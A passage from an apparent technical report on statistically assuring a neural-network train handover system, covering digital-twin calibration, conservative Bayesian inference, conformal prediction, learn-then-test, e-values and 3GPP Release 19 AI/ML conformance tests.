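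For a radio network, the simulator is often a digital twin, a model of a particular place that traces how radio waves travel between its buildings and other surfaces. Its map may be wrong even if its physics is accurate. *TRACE* (Masrur, Khosravirad and Güvenç, 2026) lists errors in the position, height, footprint and orientation of buildings, and uses the difference between measured and simulated signals to correct the model. *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025) adjusts the properties of materials to match measured signal strength, and notes that no single parameter can remove the mismatch because geometry, materials and reflections interact. *Site-Specific Location Calibration and Validation of Ray-Tracing Simulator NYURay at Upper Mid-Band Frequencies* (2025) corrected position errors in the measurements, which improved location accuracy by 42 per cent where the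 antennas had a line of sight to each other but by only 14 per cent where they did not.

Published checks often compare average signal levels. *3D Wi-Fi Signal Measurement in Realistic Digital Twin Testbed Environments* (2026) compared a simulated office with measurements at 21 points and found an average error of 0.97 decibels after removing a constant offset. That is good enough for planning Wi-Fi coverage, but a constant offset is the kind of error that doubled the failure rate in the handover example. The 21 signal levels also cannot show whether the simulator reproduces rare dips accurately.

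A safety team would need a stricter check. It could calibrate the twin on some days of recordings, keep other days for the comparison, and run the handover network through the same journeys in reality and in the twin. The twin should reproduce the network's decisions and the distribution of gaps, including the long ones. With the tail fitted earlier, 10,000 real handovers would contain on average 500 gaps above 0.2 seconds, about 54 above 0.4, 9 above 0.6 and fewer than one above a second. The team can therefore use the recordings to test the twin well at 0.4 seconds, but barely at all at one second, the length that counts as a failure. For gaps that long, confidence in the twin depends on its physics and on evidence that the same physics still applies when a handover goes wrong.

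### Combining a modest belief with a clean test

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates, and updates it with test results. An assessor usually has some knowledge to base the prior on, such as proofs about the network or the record of similar products, but can rarely justify a complete distribution. When a test produces few or no failures, the unjustified details of the prior can strongly affect the result.

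In 2011, Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed a way round this, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80 per cent sure that this network fails in at most 1 in 100,000 handovers." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that the worst prior for a belief of this form has only two possible failure rates. After a clean test, one is the stated goal ε, the highest rate the belief allows. The other lies just above the claimed limit p, where a bad network is hardest to tell from a good one. If θ is the prior belief and n handovers succeed,

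confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.00001 and p = 0.0001, confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 17,300 handovers, so the test train would need 58 days instead of 100.

| Prior belief that the network meets 1 in 100,000 | Clean handovers needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
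| 95% | 0 |

The 95 per cent here is the probability that the network meets its target, given the prior belief, unlike the confidence level in the zero-failure rule. The claim in the running example would need rewording to make clear which of the two meanings applies.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90 per cent prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10 per cent belief, 476 million are needed. Even with a strong prior belief, the strictest targets remain impractical to test. Demonstrating the SIL 4 ceiling of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would still take 75 million hours, given 90 per cent belief that the failure rate is a hundred times lower than the ceiling. No amount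 of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than ε, the goal in the prior belief.

The method also requires many more handovers after a failure. Under the worst prior, a good network would almost never fail, so a single failure is strong evidence that the network is not good. The assessor has to state the lowest possible failure rate. If that limit is 1 in 10 million, one failure raises the requirement from 17,300 handovers to about 84,700, whereas the Clopper–Pearson method requires 47,400 after one failure.

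### How much of the result comes from the prior

One objection is that the conclusion depends more on the prior than on the test. At 90 per cent belief, the odds in favour of the network are already 9 to 1, and the test only has to raise them to 19 to 1. At 95 per cent, the team need not test at all, which gives anyone who wants the network approved an incentive to claim that much confidence.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reply that the method at least confines the judgement to a few stated numbers, whereas a complete prior adds assumptions that nobody has defended. They suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems that turned out to be sound after similar verification, with an allowance for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle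 Software*, recommend using formal procedures to question experts and recalculating the result for every defensible value of θ. Operators can also limit the damage from a wrong prior by starting with a few vehicles and adding more as the clean record grows, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls "confidence bootstrapping".

The reply deals with hidden assumptions better than with the source of the belief. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that finding evidence for strong enough priors was an unsolved problem. Conventional safety software may have decades of comparable products to count, but a new kind of handover network has few. In the table, raising the belief from 80 to 90 per cent halves the testing, yet it is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish those two numbers. The team could reasonably plan for the lowest value that a sceptical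 assessor would accept, which may leave only a small saving.

A conservative result is also only the most pessimistic one for a given belief and statistical model, and a better model can be more pessimistic still. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one case, an analysis that distinguished the two kinds of failure required about a thousand times more failure-free operation after a single failure than an analysis that combined them. With a weaker prior, no amount of failure-free operation would restore confidence. Late handovers and handovers to the wrong station might also need to be analysed separately.

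Salako and Muhammad also allowed for doubt about whether the trials were independent. Confidence first rose as trials without failure accumulated, then fell towards zero. This is because a very long run without failures can also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout, which a prior belief about the network's quality cannot rule out.

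## Computing guarantees from held-out data

Engineers must choose some settings around a network that training does not fix, such as the safety margin on a prediction or the signal difference that triggers a handover. A poor choice can make the system unsafe even if the network rarely fails. Two statistical methods provide a guarantee for these choices by using calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Conformal prediction adds an error margin to each output, and learn-then-test selects settings that meet a failure target. Both need only the network's inputs and outputs, so a railway could apply them to a network whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Neither method relies on a fitted tail distribution or a prior belief, but the calibration data must resemble the data in service.

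### Conformal prediction

Suppose a network predicts how strong a new base station's signal will be one second after a train switches to it. Before allowing the handover, the radio needs an estimate of how far below the prediction the signal might fall. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) warn in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* that deep networks tend to be overconfident, so the network's own confidence may not be reliable. They were the first to apply conformal prediction, which statisticians introduced in the late 1990s, to AI for communication systems.

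An engineer runs the network on n calibration examples and gives each one a score that measures the error. Here the score is the number of decibels by which the prediction exceeded the measured signal. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and, for an allowed miss rate α, takes the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 100 examples and α = 0.05, the formula gives 95.95, so k is 96. Suppose the 96th smallest score is 6 decibels. Whenever the network later predicts −85 dBm, the software around it reports "−91 dBm or stronger". This range, called a prediction set, contains the true signal with at least 95 per cent probability.

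The method also works when a network chooses between options. If a network picks a beam, the score can measure how unlikely the correct beam was according to the network's output. The set contains every beam whose score is within the limit, so it may hold one beam in an easy case and five in a hard one.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new one does not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to occupy any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. It lies within the limit exactly when it is among the 96 smallest, which has a probability of 96/101, or 95.05 per cent. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding k up makes this at least 1 − α. Using the 95th smallest score as the limit would give only 94.1 per cent, which is why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n.

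This argument does not depend on the quality of the network, so a bad network gets the same guarantee as a good one. However, the bad network's large errors make its prediction sets too wide to be useful.

A strict target needs many examples because position k exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9,999 for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With fewer examples, k falls beyond the last score, and the only set that meets the guarantee contains every possible value. With exactly 9,999, the margin equals the largest error in the calibration data, so one faulty measurement could determine it.

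### The failure rate and the chance of being misled

The conformal guarantee needs 9,999 examples, a third of the 30,000 clean handovers that the zero-failure rule requires for the same rate, but it is a weaker claim. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Some of these sets contain no large errors and give a margin that is too small. With 9,999 examples, the chance that the margin misses more often than 1 time in 10,000 is 0.9999^9,999, or 37 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 examples, as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

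A full claim therefore needs both the failure rate α and δ, the chance that the calibration data lead the team to accept a system that fails more often than α. In the running example, α is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 5 per cent. The phrase "guaranteed with 90 per cent probability" is ambiguous because the remaining 10 per cent could be α or δ, which have very different consequences for a train.

### An average over conditions

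The conformal guarantee also averages over the places and speeds at which handovers happen. Suppose 1 per cent of handovers take place in tunnels. A prediction set with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 could miss the true signal in 1 of every 100 tunnel handovers and still meet its guarantee, provided it never missed on open track. With α = 5 per cent, it could miss in every tunnel handover. The same could happen on rare high-speed runs. Uneven miss rates are likely because networks tend to make their largest errors in situations with few training examples, while the margin is the same everywhere.

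One remedy is to calibrate each condition separately. A guarantee of 1 in 10,000 for tunnels alone needs at least 9,999 tunnel handovers. If the recordings come from normal traffic, that requires about a million handovers in total, which would take the fleet of 100 trains 33 days and a single test train nine years. Each further distinction, such as tunnels in snow, increases the number again. Engineers also cannot keep dividing the conditions until every input has its own guarantee. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* that such guarantees are generally impossible. An exact combination of signal measurements hardly ever occurs twice, so past data cannot show how the network will perform on it without further assumptions.

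Exchangeability allows some dependence between examples. Cohen and colleagues explain that examples may share a hidden context, such as the state of the radio channel, as long as they are independent given that context. Calibration data from one snowy day could therefore support a guarantee for other handovers on that day, but not for handovers in spring. Methods that keep adjusting the margin in service can handle such changes, though they control only the long-run average.

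### Power control under an interference limit

A prediction set is useful for safety when the system chooses an action that is acceptable for every value in the set. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025), a review of such methods for wireless networks, gives the example of a transmitter that reuses a licensed user's frequency and must keep its average interference below a limit. The transmitter has to predict its channel to the licensed receiver because the interference depends on that channel.

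Conformal prediction turns the forecast into a set of plausible channels. The transmitter then uses the highest power that would keep the interference below some level γ for every channel in the set. The interference can exceed γ only when the set misses the true channel, which happens with a probability of at most β. If the interference can never exceed a maximum M, then

average interference ≤ γ + β × M.

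For example, if the average must stay below 1 unit and the maximum is 20, the engineer could choose β = 0.02 and γ = 0.6.

The power this permits depends on the score. Simeone and colleagues compare two scores for the same predictor. The first measures how far a possible channel value lies from a single forecast, which gives one continuous range. The second draws several possible futures from the predictor and measures the distance to the nearest. It suits a channel that will either stay stable or drop sharply, because the set can include both outcomes without the values in between. The resulting set was much smaller, so the transmitter could use more power. The example explains the mechanism, but it covers only one stretch of channel and the review states no error level or sample size, so it does not measure the benefit.

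### When the budget fixes the size of the set

Often a radio cannot afford the set that a chosen miss rate would require. A base station may have time to try only two beams, and its engineers then need to know how often the best beam is missing from those two. Su and colleagues study this reversed problem with a method called backward conformal prediction. If q is the score of the most plausible option left out, then

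estimated miss rate = (sum of calibration scores + q) / ((n + 1) × q).

The calibration scores show how implausible the network usually rated the correct answers. If it rated even the most plausible excluded option as far less plausible than that, the set probably contains the correct answer. With 1,000 calibration examples, an average score of 0.1 and q = 2, the estimated miss rate is 5.1 per cent.

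The estimate differs from case to case, and its guarantee again holds on average. If each miss counts as 1 divided by the miss rate estimated for that case, and each success counts as 0, the average over all cases is at most 1. For example, a miss at an estimated 1 per cent counts as 100, and a miss at 50 per cent counts as 2. The estimates are therefore not too optimistic overall, but any one of them may be.

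Su's team tested the idea on three tasks and repeated each experiment 500 times with different calibration and test samples:

| Task | Data | Constraint on the set |
|---|---|---|
| Find which of four Wi-Fi subcarriers suffers interference | Simulated signals; 3,000 held-out examples per subcarrier at each of two interference strengths | Limited budget for countermeasures |
| Estimate a user's distance from a large antenna array | 5,000 simulated positions at each of two noise levels, half of them for fitting the model | Beam gain of at least 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the ideal |
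| Pick the best of eight beams | 85,157 user positions from a ray-traced outdoor scene, 10 per cent of them held out | One, two or three beams to try on average |

In all three tasks, the conformal estimates met the average guarantee, but estimates based on the predictor's own confidence often did not. The confidence-based estimates did worst in the distance task, where the predictor was a fitted probability model rather than a neural network. It assigned a miss probability close to zero to many of the cases it then missed, so relying on its estimates would have been most dangerous where the estimated risk was lowest.

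For the beam task, the team also computed a single upper bound on the miss rate of the whole system, valid with a chosen confidence of 90 per cent. This form is closer to what a safety case needs because it states both α and δ. The bound held in the required share of runs. A refined version of the backward method usually gave more accurate estimates, but in most of the settings the team tried, they were too low too often to serve as a bound at that confidence.

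The formula also limits how small a miss rate the backward method can report. Scores cannot be negative, so the estimate is never below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. Many of these experiments use 1,000 examples, which puts the minimum at about 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would again take 9,999 examples.

### Learn-then-test

The handover network has its own settings, which might include how much stronger a neighbouring station must be before the train switches and how long it must stay stronger. If engineers test 20 combinations of these settings, an unsafe one is more likely to pass by luck, as with repeated retraining.

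Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed learn-then-test in 2021 to correct for this. The method assumes that every candidate is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate exceeds α, and keeps only those for which the data provide sufficient evidence against this assumption. It measures that evidence with a p-value, the highest probability that an unsafe candidate would produce results at least as good as those observed. For n handovers without a failure, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ.

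With one candidate, a p-value of 5 per cent or less is enough for 95 per cent confidence. Testing 20 candidates raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates, so each candidate needs a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. Even if all 20 are unsafe, the chance that any of them passes is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5 per cent. This bound holds even when all the tests use the same recordings, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

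The number of clean trials for each candidate becomes ln(K/δ)/α, where K is the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Clean handovers needed for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 46,000 |
| 20 | 59,900 |
| 100 | 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 |

Going from 1 candidate to 20 doubles the required test length, and going from 20 to 1,000 increases it by only another two-thirds. But a longer test rejects more good candidates. A candidate that fails in 1 of 50,000 handovers has a 55 per cent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, but only a 30 per cent chance of completing 60,000.

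The guarantee holds for all passing candidate settings at once, so the team can choose among them by any criterion, such as the fewest unnecessary handovers, without weakening it. If none passes, the team must collect more data or change the network.

The table gives the number of trials per candidate, so comparing 20 handover settings would take 1.2 million real handovers, or a simulator good enough to replace them. Engineers can compare 20 margins on a signal prediction by replaying one set of recordings. They cannot reuse recordings this way for handovers, because a setting that switches earlier puts the train on a different station, and the recording does not contain what would have happened there. Simeone and colleagues describe a partial solution for a base station that alternates between two scheduling methods. It predicts what the unused method would have achieved, giving extra weight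 to records of that method from similar traffic. In their example, prediction ranges without this weighting missed some of the true queue lengths. Because the approach relies on past records, it cannot help with a setting that no train has used.

### Testing candidates in a fixed order

A team can avoid the correction by ranking the candidates from most to least promising before it looks at the calibration data. It then tests them in that order, each at the full 5 per cent level, and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe candidate can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. Each candidate therefore needs 30,000 clean handovers instead of 60,000.

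This suits the handover network because a simulator can provide the ranking. If the simulator is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but a poor candidate near the top of the list may end the test before it reaches the good ones. A team that needs only one setting can stop as soon as one passes, so in the best case it runs no more trials than it would for a network with no adjustable settings.

Several requirements can apply at once. A handover setting, for example, might have to avoid both long interruptions and switching back and forth. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on learn-then-test and its extensions, shows that the team can compute a p-value for each requirement and use the largest. A setting that violates any requirement then has at most the permitted chance of passing, and the team does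 not have to divide δ by the number of requirements.

### Packet scheduling experiments

Farzaneh and Simeone apply these methods to a learned scheduler in a simulator from Nokia. Four weights set the importance of channel quality, queue length, waiting time and fairness. Multiplying each weight by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 gives 256 candidate settings. The average delay for the most urgent traffic had to be at most 10 milliseconds, with δ = 20 per cent. Over 100 random splits of the data, conventional tuning chose a setting that exceeded the limit in 66 splits, while learn-then-test never did.

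That gap probably overstates the benefit. According to the monograph, conventional tuning picks the setting with the lowest measured delay. Learn-then-test would accept that setting whenever it accepted any. The results can therefore differ this much only if learn-then-test often accepted no setting, or if the conventional tuning optimized a different objective.

A further experiment added a delay limit of 12 milliseconds for a second class of traffic. When the test covered only one class, the chosen setting broke the other's limit in 83 or 87 per cent of runs, depending on which class was left out. Testing both limits together kept both delays under control. Safety engineers could expect similar failures if they certified a handover network for interruptions without also testing for unnecessary handovers.

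Average delay is also a poor measure of the late packets that matter for safety. In the same simulator, a setting that met the 10-millisecond limit on average delay still delayed more than a tenth of packets by over 10 milliseconds. Requiring at least 90 per cent of packets to arrive within the limit led to a different setting with far fewer long delays.

The choice of p-value becomes critical when the failure target is very low. For average delays, the monograph uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded quantity and gives

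p-value = exp(−2n × (α − measured average)²).

If no handover fails and α is 1 in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 million handovers to reach 5 per cent, while the exact calculation for binary events needs 30,000. The inequality needs more because it allows for quantities that vary widely, and rare failures vary very little. A team that copied the method from the scheduling experiment without changing the formula would conclude that its target was impossible to test.

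All these comparisons, like those of Su and colleagues, draw the calibration and test data at random from one pool, so exchangeability holds by design. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works in practice, but they provide no evidence that recordings from a real network would resemble the data encountered later in service.

### E-values and tests that stop early

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the team fixes the length of the test in advance. An e-value removes this restriction by treating the test as a bet against the presumption that the network is unsafe. The team starts with a stake of 1 and after each handover multiplies it by

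1 + μ × (α − L),

where L is 1 if the handover failed and 0 if it succeeded. The number μ, between 0 and 1/(1 − α), sets the size of the bet. Each success raises the stake slightly, and each failure cuts it sharply. If the true failure rate is α or higher, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the bet makes no profit in the long run.

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that the stake in such an unprofitable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The team can therefore check the stake after every handover and stop as soon as it reaches that level, with 95 per cent confidence that the network meets its target. If the team tests 20 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, each stake has to reach 400 times its starting value.

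The size of the bet determines how the test responds to failures. The fixed plan in this table is the Clopper–Pearson test, where the team must choose a row beforehand:

| Failures | Fixed plan | E-value, μ = 0.5 | E-value, μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 59,900 | 37,400 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 73,800 | 57,600 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87,600 | 77,700 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 129,200 | 138,000 |

With μ = 0.8, a perfect run takes 25 per cent longer than the fixed plan for zero failures, but the team can continue testing after a failure without having planned for it. The larger bet is better if failures are very rare, and the smaller one is better if there are several. A team that is unsure can put half the stake on each, because the average of two e-values is also a valid e-value. It can also change μ during the test, as long as it decides before seeing the next result.

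A test that stops early covers fewer conditions, a drawback the table omits. Ville's result requires that an unsafe network have at least an α chance of failing at every handover, given everything observed so far. A network that fails only in snow doesn't meet this requirement in summer, so the stake can pass 20 even if the network is unsafe. The team should therefore set a minimum test duration that includes winter, much as 3GPP sets a minimum time for tests on fading channels.

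### Concentrating tests on promising settings

E-values also let the team decide during the test which candidates to test more. In another scheduling experiment, Farzaneh and Simeone compared 20 settings, with the same average limit of 10 milliseconds, δ = 10 per cent and a budget of 2,000 simulated episodes. In three of every four rounds, the method tested the unapproved setting with the highest stake. Otherwise, it picked one at random. After about 335 episodes, it had approved half as many good settings as purely random testing had after all 2,000. These results are averages over 200 runs.

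Simeone and colleagues report a similar gain for a scheduler with adjustable fairness and transmission power. With the same amount of calibration data, the adaptive method could guarantee some delay limits below 7 milliseconds, while the ordinary method could not approve any setting for limits that short.

The adaptive method looks even faster under a looser criterion, the false discovery rate, which limits the average share of approved settings that are unsafe. With a limit of 10 per cent, the method reached the same halfway mark after about 150 episodes. This criterion is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but a train uses one setting at a time, and engineers choosing from the list for other merits may pick an unsafe one. A safety claim needs the stricter criterion, which limits the chance of approving any unsafe setting.

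### Adding cheap labels

Real handovers are expensive, while a digital twin can predict the outcome of millions. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

failure rate ≈ average predicted by the twin + average of (real outcome − twin's prediction).

The estimate combines two averages. The first is the average of the digital twin's predictions over many situations. The second corrects the twin's bias, using a smaller number of real handovers for which the team also has the twin's prediction. The estimate is right on average even if the twin is poor, provided both groups of situations come from the same conditions. A good twin makes the correction small and consistent, so the team needs fewer real trials.

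Farzaneh and Simeone tested this on 20 scheduler settings, allowing at most 30 per cent of episodes to average more than 10 milliseconds. With 80 real labels, the combined method approved 94 per cent of the good settings, compared with 59 per cent using real labels alone. But they built the artificial labels partly from each setting's true failure rate, which would not be available to a real twin, so the improvement is only illustrative. A poor source of labels can increase the number of real trials needed. The monograph describes a version that guards against this by learning during the test how much to rely on the artificial labels.

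For rare failures, this saving is limited. Suppose the real network fails in 1 of 10,000 handovers for a reason that the twin does not model. Simulated handovers will never expose that failure, and the chance of missing it in n real ones is 0.9999ⁿ. The team therefore still needs about 30,000 real handovers for 95 per cent confidence, unless it has other grounds for trusting the twin. A good twin can still reduce the number of extra trials needed when a few failures are observed.

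### How far the experiments are from safety targets

The wireless experiments use much looser limits than the claim for the handover network:

| Case | Performance limit | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 256 settings | Average delay of 10 ms | 20% |
| Scheduling, two traffic classes | Average delays of 10 and 12 ms | 10% |
| Adaptive scheduling, 20 settings | Average delay of 10 ms | 10% |
| Scheduling with cheap labels | 30% of episodes above 10 ms | 10% |
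| Running example | 0.01% of handovers interrupted for more than 1 s | 5% |

The strictest failure-rate limit in the scheduling experiments requires 90 per cent of packets to arrive on time, which allows 1,000 times as many failures as the running example. Simeone and colleagues mention a delay limit that the system may exceed with a probability of only 10⁻⁵, and Farzaneh and Simeone mention a packet error rate below 10⁻⁵, but neither work demonstrates that level of reliability.

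The proofs hold for any α, so the obstacle is collecting enough data. At α = 10⁻⁵, each of 20 candidates would need about 600,000 trials without a failure. A receiver that decodes 950 blocks a second could complete these in under 11 minutes per candidate, if its errors were independent. The fleet of 100 trains would need 20 days of handovers for each setting, and would be carrying passengers while using a setting that had not yet been approved.

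## How mobile network standards test AI features

3GPP has begun to write performance tests for neural networks in the radio link. Release 19, a recent edition of its 5G standards, covers three uses. In channel prediction, a device forecasts its channel state information (CSI). In beam management, it measures a few of a base station's beams and estimates which of the others is strongest. In positioning, it works out its location from the signals it receives. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Release 19 moved all three from study into the standards. None of them decides when a train changes base stations, so the tests do not cover the handover network in the running example. A train radio could still contain these features, and its supplier might offer a pass on these tests as evidence of safety.

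Within 3GPP, the working group RAN4 sets performance requirements, and another group, RAN5, turns them into laboratory test procedures. According to 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG*, the Release 19 project has a performance part, due in March 2026, but no testing part, so RAN5 needs a separate project for the procedures. RAN4 works from company proposals, which a moderator collects in a topic summary before each meeting. The group records what it accepts in a "way forward" (WF). A certifying body that receives one of these documents should check which kind it is, because a proposal may have had only one supporter.

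### The channel-prediction test

A base station with several antennas can adjust the signal from each one so that the signals reinforce one another at the device. This set of adjustments is called a precoder, and the best one depends on the channel. Because channel measurements soon go out of date, the device predicts the channel and recommends a precoder based on that prediction.

The phone maker OPPO outlined a test procedure in 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025):

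1. The test equipment sends known signals to the device.
2. The device measures them and predicts the channel at a slightly later time.
3. The device reports the precoder that suits its prediction.
4. The test equipment sends data with that precoder and measures the throughput, the amount of data that gets through per second.

The tester also measures the throughput with precoders picked at random, and divides:

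γ = throughput with predicted precoders / throughput with random precoders.

In February 2026 RAN4 agreed on a ratio of 2.2, according to 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026), a draft record of the meeting. The same value applies whether the base station and the device transmit on separate frequencies (FDD) or take turns on one (TDD). OPPO and Huawei had proposed 1.8, the existing requirement for predicted precoders, in 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][131] NR_AIML_air_part1* (2026). Samsung's proposal in the same document describes the signal level as where a device using its own predictions reaches 90 per cent of its maximum throughput. At that level, the device passes if it reaches no more than 41 per cent with random precoders.

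### How RAN4 chose the limit

Random precoding is easy to beat. The realistic alternative to AI is sample and hold, in which the device reports the channel it last measured. MediaTek, a chip maker, simulated both comparisons before the February meeting. On the main test channel, AI prediction beat random precoding by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4, but beat a conventional precoder by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. If MediaTek calculated both ratios at the same signal level, the conventional precoder would beat random precoding by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.8. A device without a neural network might then pass the test, so a pass does not show that AI prediction is better than the method it replaces.

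When RAN4 chose the limit, it considered the conventional method of removing outliers from the companies' simulation results and averaging the rest. The group instead agreed to use the worst result that was no worse than sample and hold, as 3GPP's *WF on [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) records. This is a reasonable way to set a minimum for phones, because it does not exclude a design that works as well as existing ones. But the limit is based on what suppliers could already achieve, so it is not a failure target.

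The companies' results also differed widely. OPPO thought this was probably because some simulated channels were easier to predict than others. If so, the same device could also score differently on two laboratories' channel emulators.

### A second fading profile

Generalisation is a neural network's ability to cope with conditions absent from its training data. To test it, RAN4 agreed in February to repeat the channel-prediction test on a second synthetic fading profile. In the main profile, TDLA30-20, the echoes have a delay spread of 30 nanoseconds, or path differences of about 9 metres. In the second, TDLC300-20, the spread is 300 nanoseconds, or about 90 metres. Both have a maximum Doppler shift of 20 hertz, so the channel changes equally fast in both.

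Apple opposed the extra test, arguing that a different channel model "doesn't meaningfully test generalization". There is a good reason for this objection. Gao and colleagues list four cases that 3GPP distinguishes:

| Case | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset A | Unused part of A |
| 2 | Dataset A | Dataset B |
| 3 | Dataset A, then fine-tuning on B | Unused part of B |
| 4 | A mixture of A and B | Unused data |

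Only case 2 shows how a network handles unfamiliar conditions. The agreed test does not control the training data, so a supplier can train on both public profiles, which makes the test an example of case 4. A pass then shows that the device works on two known channels, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a pass in case 2.

The two profiles also come from the same family of channel models. Gao and colleagues trained networks for CSI feedback on data from one simulator and tested them on data from another. One simulator traced rays through modelled places, while the other drew channels from statistical distributions. Without further training, the networks performed far worse on the other simulator's data, though fine-tuning on that data recovered most of the loss. A device could therefore do well on both 3GPP profiles and still perform poorly on a real line.

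The second profile makes the test harder. MediaTek's ratio over random precoding fell to between 2.3 and 2.9, which leaves little margin above 2.2. In Ericsson's November simulations on this profile, AI prediction beat the conventional method in only one of four configurations. RAN4 chose two of the four for its tests, including one in which Ericsson found no gain.

Three Nokia delegates to 3GPP had suggested a more demanding approach in *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*. The tester would vary the radio conditions and the network's configuration during the test, and the standard would specify how much performance could drop in unfamiliar conditions. However, *Position Paper* (2025) notes that larger models generalise better but use more energy, which matters more for a battery-powered phone than for a train.

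### Prediction at higher speeds

Neither profile tests whether prediction works for fast-moving devices. The phone maker vivo simulated this in November 2025 with a base station that had 32 transmitting antenna ports. The usual measure of prediction quality is squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS). For a true channel direction v and a predicted direction w,

similarity = |v · w|² / (|v|² × |w|²).

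It ranges from 0 for a useless prediction to 1 for a perfect one. When the base station sends one data stream to one antenna, the similarity is also the fraction of the best possible signal power that the device receives. The speeds in this table are those that produce the stated Doppler shift at GSM-R's 900 MHz:

| Doppler | Speed at 900 MHz | Model trained at this Doppler | Model trained at all three |
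|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 24 km/h | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| 50 Hz | 60 km/h | 0.902 | 0.907 |
| 100 Hz | 120 km/h | 0.298 | 0.296 |

At 20 hertz the prediction is almost perfect. At 100 hertz the device would receive about 30 per cent of the best possible power, a loss of 5 decibels. The channel had probably changed too much between measurement and use for either model to predict it. Gaps in the training data do not explain the loss, because the model trained at 100 hertz did no better there than the one trained at all three frequencies. More training examples would not solve the problem, though more frequent measurements might.

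Huawei's simulations also show prediction getting worse as speed rises, with a similarity of 0.998 or more at a Doppler shift of 20 hertz and 0.82 to 0.87 at 50 hertz. The agreed tests therefore use a speed at which prediction is easy. A train at 160 km/h has a maximum Doppler shift of 133 hertz at 900 MHz, which is above the highest value vivo tried. On open track, a strong direct path may make the train's channel easier to predict than a synthetic profile of reflections, but only measurements on the line can confirm that.

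Slow computation makes the problem worse. Ericsson reports an agreement that lets devices declare that they need 1, 2, 4 or 8 extra slots for calculation. A slot lasts a millisecond in one common 5G setting, while a channel with a Doppler shift of 100 hertz stays roughly constant for about 4 milliseconds. A device that needs eight extra slots would have to predict the channel much further ahead than a device that needs one.

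### Choosing beams

Release 19 supports predicting the best beam at the present moment as well as at later times. RAN4's November agreement limits the tests to the present. In them, the device measures 8 beams and predicts the best of 32. If it reports only which beam it expects to be best, the requirement takes the form

P(strength of predicted beam ≥ strength of best beam − X decibels) ≥ Y.

In November RAN4 left X and Y to be settled by simulation, and the companies' results show that the choice of values matters. With exact measurements as input, 96 per cent of Huawei's predictions came within 3 decibels of the best beam. With realistic measurement errors, 82 per cent came within 3 decibels and only 61 per cent within 1. For narrow beams with measurement errors, 92 per cent of Qualcomm's predictions came within 3 decibels and 82 per cent within 1.

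Nokia wanted X to be about 1 decibel, while Apple proposed that Y should be 90 per cent. ZTE warned that a large X would let any device pass. Huawei suggested avoiding any measure with accuracy below 80 per cent, which would again fit the requirement to what the models can do. These percentages are not link failure rates, because a beam 3 decibels below the best delivers half the power and may still carry the traffic. They also don't show how bad the remaining predictions are, which a safety engineer would need to know.

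A device might also pass without making good predictions. Xiaomi pointed out that results are easy to fake if the device reports both its prediction and the later measurement used to check it. Qualcomm added that on some metrics a device could pass without measuring anything, unless the test equipment transmitted its beams in random order. Xiaomi also found that the test channel's fixed reflection angles made a few beams the best most of the time. Even a device that reports accurately could therefore learn a shortcut. In February RAN4 agreed to turn the device between test runs, which adds some variety.

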